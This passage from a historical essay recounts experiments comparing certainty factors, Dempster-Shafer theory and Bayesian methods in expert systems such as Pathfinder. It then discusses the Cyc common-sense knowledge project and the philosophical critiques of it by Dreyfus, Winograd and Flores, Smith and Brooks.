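The procedure takes probability as the standard, so another method can match it but never beat it. The Dempster-Shafer score also depended on a strict reading of the theory. If Fred says that the streets are not icy, and he speaks carefully 80 per cent of the time, "not icy" gets a belief of 0.8 under the theory. Wise and Henrion pointed out that this belief drops to 0 if even a careful Fred has a tiny chance of being wrong, and they built such small chances of error into the reactor test. A sensible user would instead discount Fred's report a little more and get a belief slightly below 0.8. Wise and Henrion presented the reactor scores as an illustration and suggested a fairer test of the theory.

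In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, Yadrick, Perrin and Vaughan (2013) compared PROSPECTOR's method with probability theory on many computer-generated rule networks. They calculated PROSPECTOR's numbers from known probabilities, which removed human error, but its accuracy still deteriorated under some conditions. In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise (2013) also looked for the rule structures that biased each method most.

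### Sixty people and a fictitious machine

Builders had often defended the simpler calculi by saying that experts found it natural to supply the numbers these required, a claim simulations can't test. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues therefore recruited 60 volunteers at McDonnell Douglas, from experienced builders of expert systems to newcomers, for a 1989 study, *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (2013).

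Each volunteer first learned to tell from a temperature and a pressure whether an imaginary machine was malfunctioning. The chance of a malfunction was 90 per cent if both readings were high, 20 per cent if only one was, and 10 per cent if neither was. Training continued until the volunteer got about 85 per cent of answers right, close to the best possible. Ten people then used each of six methods to build a small expert system, test it and adjust it until they were satisfied. Each system diagnosed 30 new cases.

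| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one was high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMYCIN's certainty factors | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR's likelihood ratios | 85% | 26% |
| Simplified probability | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy logic | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 93% | 60% |

When the readings agreed, the choice of method made no significant difference. When they conflicted, the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems did little better than a program that always reported a malfunction, which would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. The builders of these systems understood the conflicting cases better than the results suggest, since in training they had guessed "malfunction" on such readings no more often than the other volunteers.

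Vaughan and colleagues traced the errors to the numbers in the rules. Volunteers using the two rule-based methods gave a single high reading far too much weight, apparently because they could not tune the system for both agreeing and conflicting readings. For example, if a high temperature and a high pressure each support a malfunction with a CF of 0.6, together they give a reasonable 0.84, but either one alone still gives 0.6. A single rule with both readings as conditions would fix this, and EMYCIN allowed such rules. In the simplified probability method, which did best on conflicting readings, volunteers estimated the chance of a malfunction for each of the four combinations of readings, which would be impractical with many readings.

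For each method, at least one volunteer built a very accurate system, so the experiment measured how easily people could use the methods rather than how good the methods could be. The volunteers also had only two readings and a few minutes' training, far less experience than a specialist has. But the result contradicts the argument that certainty factors are easy enough to use to make up for their weaker theory. Volunteers rated all six methods about equally easy, perhaps because each volunteer had used only one.

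Shultz (2013), in *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Modeling*, got a more favourable result for certainty factors when he tested whether they describe how people reason. Forty-four students judged the certainty of an event from two uncertain rules, and a version of MYCIN's functions predicted their answers better than averaging did (a mean correlation of 0.75 against 0.65). His earlier work with colleagues confirmed that certainty factors and Dempster's rule differ only when rules disagree, so a test in which the evidence is mostly consistent would tend to show that the choice of method hardly matters.

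### Pathfinder

The fullest comparison on a real problem used Pathfinder, an expert system that helps pathologists identify diseases from lymph node sections. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalls that when he came to Stanford from physics in the early 1980s, he was surprised when people told him that certainty factors measured uncertainty better than probability did.

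*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes the methods the team considered. The earliest version of the system used rules without numbers and annoyed its expert, Bharat Nathwani, with irrelevant questions. The team rejected fuzzy logic because pathologists disagreed about the vague terms. One called one kind of abnormal cell "rare" if four square centimetres of tissue held one to five of them, while another allowed up to ten. Four experts instead agreed on exact definitions without difficulty.

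The next version used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, and Nathwani was satisfied with it. The team then switched the program to Bayes' rule without telling him. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman followed this up with a formal study in 1988. Pathfinder then covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features of the tissue and the patient. Nathwani had estimated how often each feature occurs in each disease, and Heckerman fed the same estimates to three methods:

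- Simple Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each disease.
- Odds-likelihood multiplies likelihood ratios, as MYCIN's combining function in effect did, and so needs the same stronger independence assumptions. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
- The naive Dempster-Shafer method gives each disease a separate frame, "this disease or not". Each feature puts a mass on the disease equal to the disease's probability given that feature alone, and the program combines these masses.

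The last method has two faults that don't come from the theory itself. Evidence can only support a disease, so a finding that rules it out leaves its score unchanged. The method also counts the disease's prior probability again with every finding. If that prior is 10 per cent, ten uninformative findings would raise the disease's score to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, before rescaling. Heckerman offered the method as a warning of what can happen when novices try to cope with a conflicting literature.

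### Micromorts and gold standards

Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and recorded the features so that Nathwani and the program would work from the same list.

Heckerman scored the methods against Nathwani's judgement rather than the disease the patient turned out to have, because a sound judgement can be wrong by chance. Nathwani read each list and assigned probabilities to the diseases, which gave the descriptive gold standard. He then saw the three methods' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and assigned his probabilities again, which gave the informed gold standard. The second set of probabilities differed little from the first.

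A wrong diagnosis may lead to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, or it may leave Hodgkin's disease untreated, which cuts the chance of a cure from 90 per cent to under 20. Heckerman measured these harms in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. For serious outcomes, he asked Nathwani what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor ones, he asked how much money Nathwani would pay to avoid them. Nathwani valued small risks at $10 per micromort and would pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics, so they counted as 10 micromorts. The loss from a method's diagnosis is the extra harm expected from it compared with the best diagnosis, using Nathwani's probabilities.

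| Method | Same diagnosis as the gold standard (of 24) | Average loss in micromorts | Expert's average rating (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The gap of about 10,000 micromorts between simple Bayes and the naive Dempster-Shafer method is an additional one-in-100 risk of death for each patient. It is unlikely to be due to chance, although the losses varied enormously from case to case. Nathwani's rating of 0.03 is striking because he had been content with a similar method when he had nothing to compare it with.

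Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood led to equally good decisions, which somewhat supports the view that the choice of calculus hardly matters. They differ in how sharply they separate the leading candidates. Suppose three diseases are equally common and a finding occurs in 80, 60 and 20 per cent of their patients. After ten findings like this, simple Bayes gives the leading disease 95 per cent, while odds-likelihood gives it 57 per cent and the runner-up 43. Nathwani usually preferred the sharper answers, but in five cases he preferred odds-likelihood, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related findings twice and the weaker separation partly made up for that.

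Heckerman claimed only that the method can affect performance, and warned against extending the results to other fields. One expert supplied the probabilities, the gold standards and the values placed on each outcome. Vaughan and colleagues objected that such single-expert studies make it hard to separate the effect of the method from other factors. The only method that did badly was a non-standard one, so the study provides little evidence about Dempster's rule with a proper frame of discernment. The study also gave odds-likelihood an advantage, because Heckerman calculated the likelihood ratios from probabilities that Nathwani found easier to judge than the ratios themselves.

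### Two cases with no possible diagnosis

The table covers 24 cases because Heckerman removed two. In both of those cases, Nathwani found the trainee's list of features confusing, and simple Bayes and odds-likelihood gave all 51 diseases a probability of zero.

This can happen because both methods multiply, so a single zero rules out a disease permanently, as in Zadeh's example of the two doctors. Here every disease had a zero for at least one finding. Smets's model would put all the mass on the empty set.

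The patient might have had a disease that was not on the list, but this seems unlikely because Heckerman weighted cases by Pathfinder's own prior probability for the true diagnosis. The trainee may have misread a slide, or Nathwani may have wrongly entered zero instead of a small number. The last explanation is well supported by Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), which reports that Nathwani had been "too cavalier" with zeros, and that in early trials the program misdiagnosed more than 10 per cent of cases because an unlikely finding had eliminated the correct disease.

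The warning did occur in a real system, and both times the expert was puzzled too. But it appeared only when the zeros eliminated all 51 diseases. When they eliminated the correct disease but not all the others, the program named the wrong one.

Nathwani then reassessed all the probabilities, taking more care over unlikely events. This makes the program more accurate but removes the warning. Suppose two diseases, A and B, are equally common. A produces one finding in one patient in 1,000 and a second finding in half of patients, while B produces the first in half and the second in one patient in 10,000. With zeros in place of the small numbers, the program would rule out both diseases, which would be a warning that the findings are unusual. With the small numbers, it gives A a probability of 91 per cent. To restore the warning, the builder would have to add a separate check on how unusual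 the findings are.

Removing the two cases helped the probabilistic methods, which had failed on both, but it could not have changed their ranking by number of correct diagnoses. Even if the naive Dempster-Shafer method had been right on both, the count would have been 17 against 14 out of 26.

### Better numbers from a better structure

Pathfinder III used the reassessed probabilities but still relied on simple Bayes. Pathfinder IV replaced simple Bayes with a belief network. Heckerman used a similar design to compare the two versions on 53 referred cases.

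Nathwani scored the programs' answers without knowing which program had produced them, giving Pathfinder III an average of 7.99 and Pathfinder IV 8.94. Pathfinder III's best diagnosis matched his in 47 cases and Pathfinder IV's in 50. The average loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16, and a difference at least that large had an 8 per cent probability of arising by chance. Nathwani now valued a micromort at $20, so the improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient. Pathfinder IV took roughly 40 more hours to build.

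Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which Pathfinder IV's rating was clearly higher. Only three patients had slides showing features that depended on one another, which is where a belief network should outperform simple Bayes. In five other cases, the network helped indirectly, because Nathwani gave better estimates when he could consider one feature in light of another. In four, the improvement came from a tool that let him group diseases with the same probability for a feature and compare the groups. In two, it came from what he had learned since building Pathfinder III.

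These improvements mattered because Pathfinder was sensitive to its numbers. Ng and Abramson (2013), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, added random errors to all its conditional probabilities and ran 60 textbook cases. The original program got 98.3 per cent right. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.005 reduced this to 90 per cent, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced it to 71 per cent. This is probably partly because they added errors of the same size to every probability. An error of 0.005 hardly changes a probability of 0.5 but makes one of 0.0001 about fifty times larger. Even so, Pathfinder was much more sensitive than MYCIN. MYCIN could choose drugs that covered several organisms, whereas Pathfinder had to pick one disease from a long list of similar ones.

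Whether the numbers matter therefore depends on the task, and the Pathfinder studies refute the claim that they never matter. The studies provide much less evidence that one sensible calculus performs better than another when both use good numbers.

### Cases the tests left out

All these experiments scored the methods on how well they chose among answers listed in advance. Vaughan's machine was either working or malfunctioning, and the reactor rules covered four accidents. Pathfinder assumed that every patient had exactly one of its diseases, which Heckerman and colleagues thought reasonable because the program included so many diseases.

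In 1988 Heckerman wrote that Pathfinder's 51 diseases were virtually all those that occur in a lymph node. They were benign diseases and lymphomas. By 1992 the list had grown to more than 60, including ten metastatic diseases, cancers that have spread to the node from elsewhere. The 1988 program could not have correctly diagnosed a patient with one of these ten diseases under any of the three methods. The studies could have deliberately included such cases to measure how often the program's scores gave any warning, but none did.

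Pathfinder III treated necrotizing lymphadenitis as one disease, although it has two subtypes. One always shows dead tissue and sometimes shows many plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The other may lack dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. If the subtypes are equally common, 40 per cent of patients with the first have many plasma cells, and 40 per cent of patients with the second have no dead tissue, then each finding occurs in 20 per cent of all patients with the disease, but no patient has both. A program that merges the subtypes and assumes the findings are independent would calculate that 4 per cent of patients (0.2 × 0.2) have both, so it would keep the disease as a candidate when it should rule it out. Pathfinder IV listed the subtypes separately, and Heckerman credits this with improving one of the 12 diagnoses.

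Nathwani also found several features that he had left out of Pathfinder III because he hadn't thought of them. He thought of them when the team's new method for building the network had him compare two similar diseases at a time and list whatever would help to tell them apart.

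## Missing knowledge or the wrong kind of representation

If every gap in an expert system were like the features that Nathwani had forgotten, builders could fix brittleness by collecting more knowledge. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought they could, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project to write down what everybody knows. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and several others thought that no collection of written statements would be enough, because people rely partly on something other than statements when they deal with the unforeseen.

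### Knowledge to fall back on

XCON's maintainers responded to brittleness for years by writing more rules for particular situations, but Lenat wanted to add a different kind of knowledge. He and his colleagues observed that when people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, which is weaker but applies more widely. A physician who has never treated cholera still knows that people die without water. Some general knowledge is in encyclopedias, and the rest is common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have. People also draw analogies with distant subjects, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invading army and tries to contain it.

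*CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (Lenat, 1995) describes Cyc as an expert system whose field is all everyday objects and actions. Its statements include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. The project started at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and had taken about a hundred person-years by 1995. By then the staff had written about a million statements by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts, whereas MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975.

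Lenat wrote the statements by hand because he thought a program could learn only things closely related to the knowledge it already had. He expected that once Cyc had a million statements, it could gather more knowledge by reading. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that word statistics can't resolve such ambiguities, but that a program with a few facts about police and demonstrators can do so easily.

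One prototype shows how this was supposed to reduce brittleness. It checked personnel databases and could find employees whose records had them hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Nobody had to foresee those errors, because general statements about people ruled them out. In the cholera case, MYCIN might have caught its error if it had contained the statements that diarrhoea drains the body of water and that people die without water.

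But writing such knowledge down is slow. The 1985 article analyses the statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The wings could be small compared with a metre stick, the wings of other water birds, or the rest of the grebe. The team distinguished six meanings, which most readers would choose among without noticing, and represented each separately. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body, compared with the same proportion in other water birds.

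### Why Cyc gave up certainty factors

Cyc's statements originally had certainty factors. Lenat illustrated the problem with the probability that you can see somebody's nose but not their heart. A builder could enter 0.99982, but nobody knows the probability that precisely, only that it is high. Builders of expert systems used the fourth and fifth decimal places just to make one rule slightly override another.

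This gets worse when many people enter numbers. In an example from the project, one person gives two statements the values 95 and 94, meaning only that the first is more likely than the second. Someone else gives two unrelated statements 94.4 and 94.6 for the same sort of reason. Because all four numbers lie on one scale, the program ranks one of the first person's statements above both of the second person's and the other below both. People meant only two of the six comparisons among the four numbers. A hundred thousand numbers imply about five billion comparisons, and Lenat concluded that the scheme was unmanageable once dozens of people were making up the values. Jan Aikins had complained of a small version of this problem when Victor Yu wrote MYCIN's meningitis rules.

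The complaint is about where the numbers come from, so replacing certainty factors with probabilities would not answer it. Cyc kept numbers only where somebody had real statistics.

### Defaults and arguments

The revised system treats most statements as true by default, relying on each one until it finds a reason not to. To compare statements A and B, a person adds a third, that A is less likely than B. This records only the comparison she meant. When statements lead to opposite conclusions, the program collects the arguments on each side and compares them.

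A program that has only pairwise comparisons of strength can't always work out whether several weaker findings together outweigh a stronger one, as it could with numbers. Suppose three independent findings each double the odds of a fault and a fourth divides them by 5. Together they multiply the odds by 8/5, so the fault has become more likely. If the fourth finding divides the odds by 10 instead, the fault has become less likely. The fourth finding is stronger than each of the others in both cases, so the pairwise comparisons are the same.

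Defaults can also conflict with each other. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, discusses a puzzle that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1986. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. The program has a rule that anyone shot in the head with a loaded gun dies. It also assumes by default that loaded guns stay loaded and that living people stay alive. If it applies the default about guns, it concludes that Freda dies. But it can equally apply the default about people, conclude that Freda is alive, and infer that the gun must have become unloaded. Each conclusion breaks one default, so the program can't choose between them by counting exceptions.

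Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc, proposed that the program should choose the story whose changes have known causes. Being shot explains Freda's death, while nothing in the story explains an unloaded gun. Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, objected that this test fails once someone tells the program that removing the bullets unloads a gun, because both changes then have a known cause. He is right about the test as Guha stated it. A finer test might count the unreported events each story needs, since only the story with the unloaded gun needs a visitor who took out the bullets. But somebody would have to add this test too, after seeing the program fail.

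Lenat's team also divided the statements into contexts, because a statement that is usually true can be false in some situations. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, for example, but you can't see noses in the dark, and you can see a heart during heart surgery. Each context has assumptions, such as that there is enough light, and holds the statements that are true under them. When the program imports a statement into another context, it also has to import any assumptions that the two contexts don't share. By 1995 the staff were spending most of their time on contexts for particular situations, such as weddings, camping trips and shopping in a supermarket.

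Contexts let Cyc hold statements that contradict each other. This matters because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. Copeland shows that a program with both A and "not A" can derive in two steps that the world ended ten minutes ago. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum compared a large knowledge base to a set of separately supported hills, so that a local fault need not bring down the rest. Copeland answered, "This looks like quicksand to me", because conclusions from one part are available to all the others. A program that compares arguments would find an equally short proof that the world did not end, so it would probably reach a stalemate, which isn't much better if the contradiction spreads.

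### Doyle's exceptions and Cohen's endorsements

Other researchers had already tried to replace the numbers with reasons. Doyle (1983) noted in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* that experts readily gave the if-then part of a rule but hesitated over the number, and gave different numbers on different days. He also cited experiments in which changing the numbers by up to 30 per cent did not change the performance of most systems.

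Doyle thought that a certainty factor often stood for exceptions the expert had met but not put into words. He wrote rules in the form "A without B gives C". The program concludes C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B. One of his examples is a rule that recommends high-technology investments, with a certainty of 0.8, to clients in the 50 per cent income bracket who study the market carefully. He would replace the 0.8 with exceptions, perhaps that the client is about to retire. Experts find it hard to list exceptions in advance, so the builder starts with a plain default and adds exceptions as test cases reveal them. Doyle expected this to take no more work in the long run than using certainty factors, because improving a program that uses them requires the same analysis of where it goes wrong.

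This form of rule suits Holmes's alarm. The rule "an alarm without an earthquake means a burglary" lets the earthquake count against a burglary only when there is an alarm to explain, which no single certainty factor could do. However, the program either concludes that there was a burglary or doesn't, whereas the belief network gave a probability of 37 per cent.

Doyle hoped to recover degrees of belief after a program had reasoned with default assumptions. When these defaults conflict, the program can reach several consistent sets of conclusions. He proposed halving a set's weight for each extra statement it contains. The degree of belief in a statement is then the share of the total weight held by the sets that include it. Suppose a program has equally good reasons to conclude that a car's fault is electrical and that it isn't. If the fault is electrical, there are equally good reasons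 to blame the battery and to rule it out. The degree of belief is then 1/2 that the fault is electrical and 1/4 that the battery is to blame.

| Set of conclusions | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| not electrical | 1/2 |
| electrical, battery | 1/4 |
| electrical, not the battery | 1/4 |

The belief in an electrical fault is 1/2, and the belief that the battery is at fault is 1/4. If the builder adds a rule, held with certainty, that an electrical fault calls for an electrician, both electrical sets contain one more statement and their weights halve. Belief in an electrical fault then drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the car. Doyle offered the method only as a sketch and said he had no complete solution for probabilities that come from measurement.

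Paul Cohen, working at Stanford at about the same time, recorded the reasons themselves, which he called endorsements. An endorsement might be that a report comes from an eyewitness, that a rule may be too general, or that two findings corroborate each other. Endorsements would separate considerations that a certainty factor combined, as in MYCIN's *Pseudomonas* rule. The program then checks whether a conclusion has good enough endorsements for the task, and if it doesn't, tries to settle the doubt, such as by running another test. However, there is no general rule for ranking endorsements, so somebody has to decide in each field whether two weak reports that agree outweigh one eyewitness.

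None of these schemes would have diagnosed the blocked fuel line before someone had thought of that possibility, but they would have made the rule easier to correct afterward. A mechanic who discovers the exception can add it to a rule that has a place for exceptions, whereas in MYCIN she could only lower the rule's certainty factor.

### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that programs would fail outside tidy problems. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) uses the example of betting on horses. A program that considers each horse's age, jockey and past results might bet better than the average person. But one horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and such a fact can decide the race. A human bettor who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it matters.

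1. Almost any fact can matter in some situation, so nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand.
2. A program with enough general knowledge to cover them all must pick out the few that matter now.
3. If it picks them by rules, it needs more rules to decide when those rules apply, and so on without end.
4. People avoid this because they are already involved in the situation, with needs and habits that make some facts stand out.
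5. Adding facts therefore makes the program's difficulty worse.

Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted the second step but held that knowledge about relevance is just more knowledge. A program can have rules of thumb about where to look, and contexts let it ignore nearly everything else. The third step is also weaker than it looks, because the regress stops at the computer's lowest-level instructions, which it carries out without consulting any rule about how to apply them. The only way to find out whether the computer's procedure picks the right facts is to try it.

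Cyc's history suggests that the difficulty was serious. *Cyc* (2025), an essay by the blogger Yuxi Liu, reports that the team ended up with more than 1,000 specialised inference methods, and in 2010 permanently switched off the most general one because the program ran faster without it.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued, in *Mind over Machine* (1986), that beginners follow rules, but experts recognise a situation as like others they have met and respond without working through rules. When a builder asks experts for their rules, they recall the ones they learned as beginners. On this view, a program built from those rules should be competent at best.

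MYCIN's blinded test counts against Dreyfus's account of skill, since the program did at least as well as the specialists. But in that test, as in the Pathfinder studies, a person had already perceived and recorded the findings, so his account could still hold for perception.

### Winograd and Flores on background

Terry Winograd was known for SHRDLU, a program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores explained why they no longer expected such methods to lead to real understanding. In one of their examples, a thirsty person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, and can't find it. The answer referred to the water in the cells of an aubergine, so it was true but useless to the person asking.

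Winograd and Flores argued that what a word covers depends on the purposes and background that speakers share. Nobody can state that background completely, because understanding each statement of it requires further background. But a program's builder has to choose a fixed list of objects and properties, and the program cannot take account of anything the list omits. Winograd and Flores thought that programs could work well in fields whose terms people had already standardised, but that calling them experts was misleading. They preferred to design computers as tools that help people coordinate their work.

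Lenat largely agreed about how much speakers leave unsaid. *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) lists about twenty things that a listener infers from the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips", and ends the list with "Etc." For example, Fred wants potato chips rather than wood chips, and he wants one portion in the next few minutes. Lenat answered that listeners draw most of this from a shared stock of general knowledge, which somebody can write down. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the background never ends, because a program needs only enough of it to rule out the wrong readings of the sentence.

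In the same document, however, Lenat conceded that Cyc's first context mechanism, introduced in 1989, had proved inadequate. Importing statements took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases. Staff rarely wrote out a context's assumptions, because doing so had little short-term benefit. If one context held "if P then Q" and another held P, a query in a third might not return Q. People also found it hard to decide which context a statement belonged in. Lenat proposed instead to locate each statement along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and level of detail.

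He also named seven things that speakers share, but the 1998 document deals mainly with two of them, general knowledge and common sense. The question about water in the refrigerator depends on the current situation and the speakers' immediate goals, which the document leaves to a theory of conversation.

### Smith on meaning, and a problem with gold

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopaedia* (1991). They had argued that intelligence comes mainly from knowledge, and that a system needs broad knowledge to handle surprises. Smith thought they jumped from these plausible generalities to a detailed engineering plan without a theory to connect them. In particular, he thought they lacked an adequate account of meaning, because what a representation means depends on the circumstances in which somebody uses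 it. The clearest examples are the words "here" and "now". Smith concluded that a system needs to take part in the world its statements describe, which even a very large encyclopedia does not do.

Smith also doubted the timetable. He wrote that Lenat's team proposed, in a few years, "to accomplish what others spend lives on", meaning a theory of what kinds of thing exist. Copeland illustrates the difficulty with Lenat and Guha's definition of a substance as the set of all its instances, which makes gold the set of all gold rings, nuggets, teeth and so on. On this definition, if all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's gold teeth, gold would be the set of those teeth. The definition also gets ordinary reasoning wrong. If gold is valuable, Copeland's buckle would have been valuable had it been made of gold. That doesn't follow from every member of the set being valuable, because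 the buckle isn't in the set. Copeland expected such mistakes to do little harm in a small knowledge base but to disrupt a large one.

Lenat defended Cyc on practical grounds. It contains several small theories of time, space, causes and substances, each good enough for common cases, because philosophers had searched for millennia without finding a single correct theory. A mechanic can find water in fuel without a definition of water, and most people could not give a consistent theory of gold. But if the builders stop trying to get the theory right, they can justify it only by how well the program performs.

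### Brooks on skipping the hard part

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to central stores of knowledge altogether. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) present his argument in four steps.

1. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and then produced expert reasoning very quickly, so reasoning is probably the easy part.
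2. AI programs avoid the hard part because researchers do it for them. In a standard puzzle, a hungry person has to reach some bananas using a chair. The researcher tells the program that people can sit and stand on chairs, and leaves out everything else about chairs, which nearly solves the puzzle.
3. A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings has little need for a stored description of them, because the world itself is always up to date.
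4. Researchers should therefore build simple but complete creatures first and add abilities in layers.

One of the laboratory's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting drink cans without a central model of the building. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that a body was neither necessary nor sufficient for giving a program's knowledge meaning. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh answered Brooks's third step in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He argued that many tasks depend on things that are absent, such as future events and other people's plans, and that these tasks require concepts. The cholera patient is an example, because the danger lies in what the patient's body will have lost by tomorrow, which a physician can't simply observe.

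Brooks's second step is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on robots. It also agrees with the result of rounding off MYCIN's certainty factors. Their exact values mattered less than the findings and organisms that people had already chosen for the program.

### Collecting knowledge from experts

To study how skills pass from one person to another, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with somebody who had a working laser. The people who passed on the skill could not list everything that mattered. Collins later helped to develop an expert system for growing crystals, and learned the craft by working beside an experienced crystal grower. He concluded that the user's own skill limits how expert such a system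 can be, because the user supplies the skills that the rules cannot express. McCarthy had made much the same point about the physician who reads MYCIN's advice.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years from 1986 observing expert system builders in American laboratories. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) she reported that the builders tended to treat knowledge as a set of rules in an individual expert's head. They interviewed experts more often than they watched them work, and paid little attention to what people know about getting things done with colleagues. She traced some of the systems' brittleness to assumptions that neither the builder nor the expert had thought to mention.

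A later migraine project gave her a clear example. The program was supposed to explain the condition to patients, who often wanted to know whether it would kill them. Neurologists know that it won't, so the explanations didn't address the question.

Forsythe's findings fit Lenat's diagnosis quite well. An interviewer who had spent a day in the clinic could have added one sentence about dying, and Cyc was an attempt to write down what experts leave unsaid. Collins's laser looks like better evidence for the critics, since its builders couldn't say what they knew even when asked. But one detail that mattered was the length of an electrical lead, which anyone could write down once somebody had noticed it. Some tacit knowledge is therefore only unstated, although the lead doesn't show that a skill such as growing a good crystal can also be written down.

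### What became of Cyc

By the 2020s Cyc held about 30 million rules and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Liu. Copeland quotes Lenat and Guha's 1990 estimate that the project had a 50 to 60 per cent chance of success at best. Lenat had expected the program to start gathering knowledge by reading in the mid-1990s, but it did not. His estimate of the rules needed had already risen from one million to two and then four million. Asked why in WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1997, he said, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He thought another 20 to 40 million items would have to be added over the next decade.

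Commercial uses followed. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get matching patients, along with the reasoning for each choice. Liu reports that, by Lenat's later figures, the team had to add about 120,000 statements, but 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used in its answers were already there. This is the best evidence for the missing-knowledge diagnosis, because it suggests that general knowledge carries over to a specialist field. However, the figures are Lenat's own, and Liu also quotes anonymous former employees who suspected that much of Cyc's performance came from procedures written by hand for each customer.

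Independent judgements of Cyc are mostly unfavourable but rest on little evidence. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common sense, wrote that the AI community regards Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that researchers who need everyday knowledge use almost anything else, such as Wikipedia or WordNet, a database of word meanings. He called for a proper evaluation because nobody outside the company could say what Cyc had achieved. The company had published very few examples, and most of those combined simple classification with restrictions on which kinds of thing can go together. Its customers had kept paying for 30 years, though. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the outside reception lukewarm and suggests that this was partly because the system was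 closed.

People closer to Cyc judge it more kindly. In Stanford Magazine's obituary *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Guha said that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways of representing context, now affect most people's lives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that many who know of the project consider it a failure. Some researchers still want something like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) say in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that AI still lacks a widely available, general source of knowledge that people can check.

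Lenat's last account of Cyc, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), appeared in the year he died and proposed combining Cyc with language models. It argued that explicit knowledge makes reasoning trustworthy because a person can inspect every step and trace each statement to its source. Staff were still checking each new statement by hand. Lenat had already guessed in 1995 that most applications would combine Cyc with other methods, including neural networks, so the proposal was less of a retreat than it may seem.

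### Two explanations for one outcome

Cyc grew to several times the few million hand-written statements that Lenat had thought would be a critical mass, but it did not start to learn by itself. This counts against the strong form of his diagnosis. Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores, Smith, and Brooks would have expected this result, and Cyc's trouble with contexts and inference arose roughly where they had located the problem, in deciding what is relevant.

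But the project could have disappointed for other reasons. Thirty million statements may be too few, since nobody knows how many common sense requires. The company kept its work largely to itself, so outsiders could neither improve it nor find good uses for it. Nobody had solved the problem of translating English into Cyc's formal language, so Cyc couldn't learn by reading as planned, even if it had enough knowledge to do so. Copeland warned in 1997 that the project might collapse under its own difficulty and leave everybody "little the wiser" about its basic assumptions. Programs trained on text can now interpret the sentence about the police and the demonstrators, so Lenat was wrong that only hand-written knowledge could solve it. That doesn't show whether hand-written knowledge would have been enough.

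The critics' diagnosis is also hard to test, because they never said how much a very large store of statements could achieve before it fell short. No published study measured brittleness directly by comparing an expert system's performance on unforeseen cases with and without Cyc.

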